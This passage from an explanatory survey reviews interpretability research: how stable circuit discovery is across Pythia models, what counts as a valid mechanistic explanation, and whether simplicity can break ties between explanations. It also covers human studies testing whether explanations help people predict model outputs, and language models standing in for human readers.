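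### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Different circuits might also be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from an earlier part of a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the correct next token is D. The researchers made four sets of sequences, each with tokens from a different frequency band in the models' training data, and a fifth set that reflected natural frequencies. For each model and set, they ran an automatic circuit search on three separate samples, which gave 75 circuits.

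The circuits looked quite different from one another. The table gives the average overlap between two circuits from the same model, measured as the number of connections they share divided by the number found in either.

| Model | Same frequency band | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 47.8% | 46.5% |
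| Pythia-1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% |

Circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and this difference was statistically reliable in every model. But even two searches for the same band in the largest model shared well under half of their connections, so the difference alone does not show that the models process rare and common words with different mechanisms.

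The researchers then looked at the connections that appeared in the circuits for only one band. These did not seem specialised for that band, because adding them to the connections found for all five sets raised accuracy on the other sets by 81% to 97% as much as on their own. The models got no answers right using the band-specific connections alone, and only 1–2% of these connections turned up in all three searches. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the sets were enough for at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also indicated that the models represented the content in interchangeable ways.

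The researchers call the misleading pattern *phantom specialisation*. To check that their methods could detect real specialisation, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The methods found the difference in the six models where direct tests had confirmed separate mechanisms. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave the same general result as the copying task.

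One result fits less well. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer tokens got 92.1% of answers right on common tokens, but circuits found with common tokens got only 71.7% right on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer tokens are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. The agreement task did not show this pattern, which supports their explanation. The researchers did not check whether features inside a component specialise, and in some models they could have missed advantages of up to about 2.6 percentage points.

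The study gives researchers a good reason to run a circuit search several times and keep the connections that most runs select. Repeating the search this way may resolve many of the disagreements that Méloux and colleagues found about which parts of a network matter. It helps less with identifying the algorithm those parts carry out, because two researchers could agree on every connection in a circuit and still interpret its units differently.

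### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that there is a right answer for researchers to find. They hold that a trained network contains its own explanation, consisting of the computations it performs on what it has learned to represent, and they argue that this explanation is unique. That could be true even if current tests cannot identify it. They propose that an explanation is valid in mechanistic interpretability only if it is:

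- **Model-level:** it explains the network itself, not a larger system that also samples from the network's outputs or gives it tools.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, not just to useful fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows the process from input to output step by step, without gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** some possible result would show that it was wrong.

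The claim that the equality network compares two distances meets all four conditions, but a weighted sum fitted to the network's outputs does not, because it describes no steps inside the network. The second condition also excludes some idealised explanations, which contain deliberate falsehoods. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on its purpose and on what the reader already knows. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only interpret a network at a given level of precision.

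This definition excludes many bad explanations but gives no way to choose between good ones. The 159 mappings for the XOR network all refer to real activations, describe causes and have passed tests they could have failed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the ranking of valid explanations to a companion paper on *explanatory virtues*, which draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn and the physicist David Deutsch, among others. Kuhn's virtues are accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Deutsch values explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that they no longer fit the facts if their details are changed. The lookup-table maps in the theorem do very badly by this standard, because a few changes to the table make them fit a different algorithm just as well.

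### Whether simplicity can break the ties

The most obvious way to choose between equally accurate explanations is to prefer the simplest. This helps against the theorem only if the map counts as part of the explanation. The equality algorithm and its rivals are all short, but the matches are suspicious because a 240-entry table is needed to connect the algorithms to the network. In the real equality network, the map only has to check whether two activations are equal.

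However, judging explanations by simplicity alone favours those that leave out the interesting parts. An algorithm whose only inner variable is the final answer is simpler than one that compares pairs, and it too has an IIA of 100% on the equality network. A simpler explanation is therefore better than a rival only if it covers as many of the steps.

M* causes a different problem, because simplicity favours the usual algorithm even for a system that really is built like M*. Written as tables of 0s and 1s, the usual algorithm has twelve entries, four for each of its three rules. M* has 22, with four for D₁, sixteen for D₂ and two to copy D₂ to the output. Even with a four-entry table added to translate D₁ and D₂ into B₂, the usual algorithm has only sixteen. The simplest description of the task may therefore not be the way the system does it.

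Simplicity is least helpful for choosing between explanations of the smallest networks. One can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". If negation doesn't count as a gate, each takes three AND or OR gates. If it does, the first takes four gates and the second five. Which explanation is simpler therefore depends on a choice about notation, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra part is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. In their experiments, neither simplicity nor a preference for smaller circuits narrowed the candidates to a single explanation. Two copies of the same algorithm in different units are also equally simple, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them.

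A better test uses an intervention or a new input for which the remaining explanations make different predictions. Such a test decided between the two interpretations of h₁ and h₂, and between the usual algorithm and M*. If no such test exists, people lose little by using whichever explanation they find easier.

### Explanatory optimism

All these ways of choosing assume that people can understand at least one of the candidate explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption *explanatory optimism* and consider it necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed. The strong form is that people with enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence in some suitable class. The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour.

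The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call *alien concepts*, which affect a network's behaviour but which people could never understand. They compare their idea to the theory of computation, in which any universal computer can simulate any other, and suggest that some minds may be able to understand any other mind of a similar class. But they do not yet define these classes or argue that the conjecture is true. Chess grandmasters improved by studying AlphaZero's concepts, which is a small piece of evidence that people can learn some unfamiliar ones.

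The conjecture also needs to restrict what counts as an explanation. Otherwise the theorem of Sutter and colleagues makes the conjecture almost trivially true, because any network that meets the five conditions matches every algorithm for its task that fits inside it, including the ones people find easiest to understand. Optimists need to make the stronger claim that people can understand an explanation whose alignment map is limited and which still holds for new inputs.

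## Do explanations help people predict a network?

Only experiments can show whether the explanations people already get help them, whether or not explanatory optimists are right about what people could understand. Psychologists and philosophers also know a good deal about how people explain things to one another, and their work suggests what a useful explanation might look like.

### Why this and not that

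Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed this research because AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. Miller argues that the experts who understand a model best are poor judges of whether laypeople can use an explanation of it.

The review's main finding is that people who ask why something happened generally want to know why it happened instead of something else, usually something they expected. Philosophers call what happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat would explain that too.

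People also expect to hear only one or two of an event's many causes, and a good explainer chooses causes that suit what the listener already believes. Statistics alone, such as "most pictures like this one are spiders," tend not to satisfy listeners, who still want to know why.

Miller's running example is an imaginary program that classifies photographs of arthropods. When a user asks why it labelled a picture "Spider" instead of "Beetle", it answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. It doesn't need to mention eyes or wings. Leg count wouldn't explain why another picture is a beetle and not a fly, since both have six legs. In Miller's simplified table of features, beetles and flies differ only in their number of eyes.

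A real classifier might ignore legs, so a faithful answer requires comparing the scores the classifier gives to the two labels. Suppose a classifier adds up contributions from three features of a photograph and chooses the label with the highest total.

| Feature | Spider | Beetle | Fly | Spider minus Beetle | Spider minus Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark body | 4 | 4 | −1 | 0 | 5 |
| Eight legs | 3 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
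| Smooth back | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | −3 | 2 | 9 |

An ordinary heatmap for "Spider" would highlight the dark body most. But the dark body adds just as much to "Beetle", so it can't explain why the classifier preferred "Spider" to "Beetle". The legs explain that. Without their contributions, "Beetle" would win by 5 to 3. If the foil is "Fly", the dark body becomes the most important feature. (With interactions between features, one could not simply subtract the columns and would have to alter the photograph and run the classifier again.)

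People often ask "Why Spider?" without naming a foil, so the program has to guess it. Miller notes that reading the question as "Why Spider and not anything else?" doesn't help, because answering it requires listing every cause.

Miller also holds that showing someone a chain of causes does not yet explain anything to them. By this standard, researchers with an attribution graph of hundreds of arrows only start explaining when they group its features and choose which ones to mention. This seems right for a loan applicant, but less so for researchers. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber argue that some questions have no foil, because people ask them out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. Someone who wants a complete account of a network is asking that sort of question.

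Choosing causes to suit the listener is also risky. Miller points out that a convincing explanation may be better than the most likely one at gaining someone's trust. An explanation can therefore win trust because it is unfaithful, so trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality.

### Overrated understanding

People's sense of how well they understand something is not a good measure of their understanding. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they can explain how things work in more detail than they can.

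Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the design in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of these work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

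People rated their understanding of mechanisms higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards. Other researchers later used data from two of the original studies to estimate this drop at about half a standard deviation. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

This may be because people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker "works" and wants instructions for pairing it with a phone, not an account of radio waves. Chatbot users could easily make the same mistake. Education doesn't necessarily protect people from the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overrated their ability to explain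 topics from their own field but not everyday topics, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may be affected too.

The cause of the drop in ratings is less clear. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers people's ratings of their understanding, so they may be losing confidence in general and not only noticing a gap in what they know about one thing. None of these studies used neural networks, but there is little reason to expect people to judge their understanding of a network more accurately than their understanding of a zip.

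### Two tests of prediction

It is more informative to have people predict what a model will do. *Simulatability* is how well a person can predict a model's outputs after seeing an explanation of it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two tests, adapted from a proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim:

- In *forward simulation*, people study some examples with explanations and then predict the model's outputs for new inputs.
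- In *counterfactual simulation*, people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

In forward simulation, for example, someone who has learned that the equality network compares two pairs could predict "alike" for (0, 1, 1, 0). In counterfactual simulation, someone who has seen an explanation of why (0, 0, 1, 0) gives "not alike" could predict the output if the last 0 became a 1.

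These tests are easy to design badly. LIME explanations include the model's predicted probability, so people who see the explanation of a test input can read the output from it. Hase and Bansal therefore kept the explained inputs separate from the test inputs. They also measured how well people predicted without explanations, and required a prediction for every input. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, anyone who can label the inputs correctly can predict 90% of its outputs without learning anything about the classifier. In Hase and Bansal's forward tests, the classifier was wrong on half of the inputs, so labelling them correctly was not enough to predict its outputs well.

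### Experiments from 2018 to 2021

Hase and Bansal tested 32 students, who made 2,166 predictions about two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to classify people as earning more or less than $50,000. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation: LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule that nearly guarantees the output; Prototype, which shows a similar known case; Decision Boundary, which shows small edits that would change the output; or a combination of all four.

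LIME raised accuracy on the income task by about 11 percentage points, where the average without explanations was 71%. Prototype raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, where the average was 63%. The other eighteen comparisons found no reliable effect. The two gains are weak evidence, because about one comparison in twenty would be expected to pass the usual test of significance by chance. The margins of error were around 8 to 13 points, so the experiment could have missed fairly large benefits.

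The students rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output, on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings did not reliably predict who would answer correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A modest connection is still possible, but ratings can't replace testing whether an explanation helps people predict outputs. Students gave the combined explanations some of the highest ratings, although these did not clearly help them predict the network's outputs.

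In one failure, the network classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but the output became negative when the researchers changed three words, including "bittersweet" to "teary". According to Anchor, "bittersweet" made a positive output likely. That may have been true, but it doesn't help anyone predict the output once the word is gone. After seeing explanations, the students made only 7 of 13 predictions correctly.

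### When people can see the whole model

Even a model that people can read in full may not help them make better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices in four experiments. The model was a weighted sum of facts about each apartment, not a neural network. Participants saw a version that used either two facts or eight, with the weights either shown or hidden. The versions made the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

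In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw a model that used two facts, along with its weights, were the best at guessing its predictions. Their advantage was about 0.9 standard deviations, based on a rough conversion of the published test statistics. But they followed the model no more closely than participants who saw an eight-fact model without weights. On average, they would have done better to follow the model.

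The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not, by about 0.2 standard deviations. The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted people from the apartment's strange layout. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and for those participants, seeing the weights was essentially no longer a disadvantage. If distraction was the cause, an interface that points out unusual inputs may be more useful than one that shows how the model works. Whatever the cause, people can get better at predicting a model without getting better at noticing its mistakes.

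### Heatmaps that help, and heatmaps that don't

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested six kinds of heatmap on image classifiers. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, each person studied five photographs with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new photographs. Some people saw heatmaps, but only while studying. A control group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching regions of the photographs and did not depend on the classifier.

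The three tasks involved a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, one that distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart, and one that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives people's accuracy divided by that of a group without heatmaps, so 1 means no benefit.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
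| Unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM helped most with huskies and wolves. By the last round, people who had seen its heatmaps predicted 84% of the labels, compared with 63% for people without heatmaps. The benefits for leaves were smaller, and no method helped with foxes.

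Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed for foxes because they show which parts of an image a classifier uses, but not which features of those parts it responds to. A heatmap that highlights the ears doesn't show whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. Knowing the location is enough when one animal stands on snow and the other on grass, but not when the highlighted regions look alike. The data fit this explanation, since heatmaps helped less when these regions were more similar, though three tasks are few to generalise from.

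The researchers also compared usefulness with a standard faithfulness score, which measures how much deleting the most highlighted pixels lowers the classifier's score. Heatmaps with higher faithfulness scores were no more useful and perhaps slightly less, so developers can't assume that improving this score helps people. Faithfulness may still matter, because deleting pixels creates strange images and is only one imperfect way to measure it.

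### A language model's account of itself

A language model can explain its answers in words, so its explanations can name what matters in an input, which a highlighted region does not. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations help. They showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to a changed version, such as "Do some birds fly?" in place of "Do all birds fly?" The volunteers then saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again.

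With the explanation, the volunteers' accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth describe the improvement in accuracy as consistent in their abstract, but accuracy did not improve for two of the seven kinds of changed question. A gain of two percentage points across 700 predictions could well be due to chance. The volunteers also always answered first without the explanation and then with it. Colin and colleagues had criticised this order in earlier studies, because people may improve just by seeing the same material twice.

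The volunteers' written reasons show how explanations affected their predictions. One explanation mentioned a programme of free or cheaper school lunches, and a volunteer used this to work out how GPT-4 would answer a related question about lunches. In another case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer inferred that it would call police work dangerous and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one. Explanations also failed when the new question changed a condition they had not covered. For questions that reversed an assumption, accuracy was 40% even with explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing.

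These experiments are a limited guide to mechanistic interpretability because they gave people heatmaps, weights, similar cases and written reasons, but no circuits or internal features. Their mixed results don't show whether a circuit would help an engineer predict a model. The closest evidence is a study in which four chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's concepts, but they had unusual expertise.

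### Language models as substitute readers

Researchers often score explanations by having another language model read them in place of a person. This is quick and cheap, but tests with people can be cheap too. Colin and colleagues put the cost of theirs at about $50 per method and task.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a version in which the reader has the same architecture as the explained model and learns to predict its outputs. The score is

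accuracy of a reader with explanations − accuracy of a reader without them

If the readers get 78% and 70% right, the explanations score the difference, 0.08. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses a similar comparison for counterfactual tests. Its reader sees the model's original answer whether or not the explanation is included, so the answer alone can't account for any improvement.

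The score measures how much an explanation helps a particular reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites a positive correlation between the score and human evaluations, which is some evidence that it tracks usefulness to people. But a machine can use information that a person can't. A trained machine reader could learn that highlighted punctuation means a wrong answer, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system, and predict the model's outputs very well without learning anything about how the model works. A machine might also benefit from an interaction among ten words, whereas people can combine only about four variables at once.

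The choice of reader can determine whether an explanation seems to help or do harm. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations written by two Qwen models with five different readers, from the small Gemma-3-12B to the more capable Opus 4.8. The models' original explanations helped none of them. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped the weak readers but made the strong ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. Nobody knows which of the five readers is most like a person, but researchers can check such claims without any reader by changing the input and running the model again.

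Hong and Roth directly compared people with language models used as substitutes for them. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 31 percentage points and of a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 for the volunteers. These figures are not fully comparable because they come from different sets of questions. The language models also seem to have been free to decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from answering more often. Even on the questions that people also answered, the language model made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both had tossed coins.

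A language model can still provide a useful first check on explanations, but its score is not evidence of how well people understand them until researchers have compared it with people's scores on the same kind of explanation and task.

### Whether prediction asks too much

One objection to simulatability is that nobody could meet this standard for a complex model. A person who could predict every move AlphaZero makes would play chess as well as AlphaZero. If understanding required such predictions, people could never understand a system that was better than them at its task.

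The experiments measure whether an explanation improves people's predictions on chosen inputs. They don't require people to predict everything a network does, and there is good reason not to. Researchers can also ask easier questions. For example, someone who knows that Claude 3.5 Haiku identifies a state before naming its capital can predict that replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model will produce "Sacramento". They don't need to predict what the model would write on any other subject.

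In another way, simulatability is too weak a test. A false explanation can pass it, as the counting story does on inputs of 0s and 1s, and people can predict many of a language model's answers just by knowing the correct answers. A good score is therefore little evidence for an explanation unless the test inputs are chosen to rule out both possibilities.

In counterfactual tests, people also can't ask follow-up questions as they would in ordinary conversation. The researchers choose an explanation before revealing the altered input, so the explanation may address the wrong foil. GPT-4's explanations failed in this way when they didn't cover the condition that had changed. Follow-up questions might make explanations more useful, so tests that don't allow them may underestimate how much an explanation can help.

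Most people also ultimately want explanations for something other than predicting the network. For an auditor, a more direct test is whether an explanation helps them find errors. Colin and colleagues mention a study that used artificial data with known biases and asked people which features influenced the model. Concept-based explanations and examples of altered inputs helped people no more than seeing no explanation. Such tests have clear right answers, but researchers can score them only if they already know what is wrong with the model.

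For an engineer, the natural test of an explanation is whether it helps them repair a model. Researchers could ask a group of engineers to remove a bias from a model, give only some of them the explanation, and compare the resulting models on new inputs. This would reveal explanations that sound helpful but lead to incomplete repairs. It would be a poor test of understanding by itself, though, because an engineer can sometimes fix a model by adding data without knowing why it failed.

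Scientists may want to learn something from a network that they can use without it. The leaf experiment came close to testing whether people can do this, but participants had to predict the classifier's labels, not identify the leaves correctly. A person who learned to copy the classifier's mistakes would have done well. To find out whether participants had learned any botany, researchers would have to ask them to identify new leaves without the classifier.
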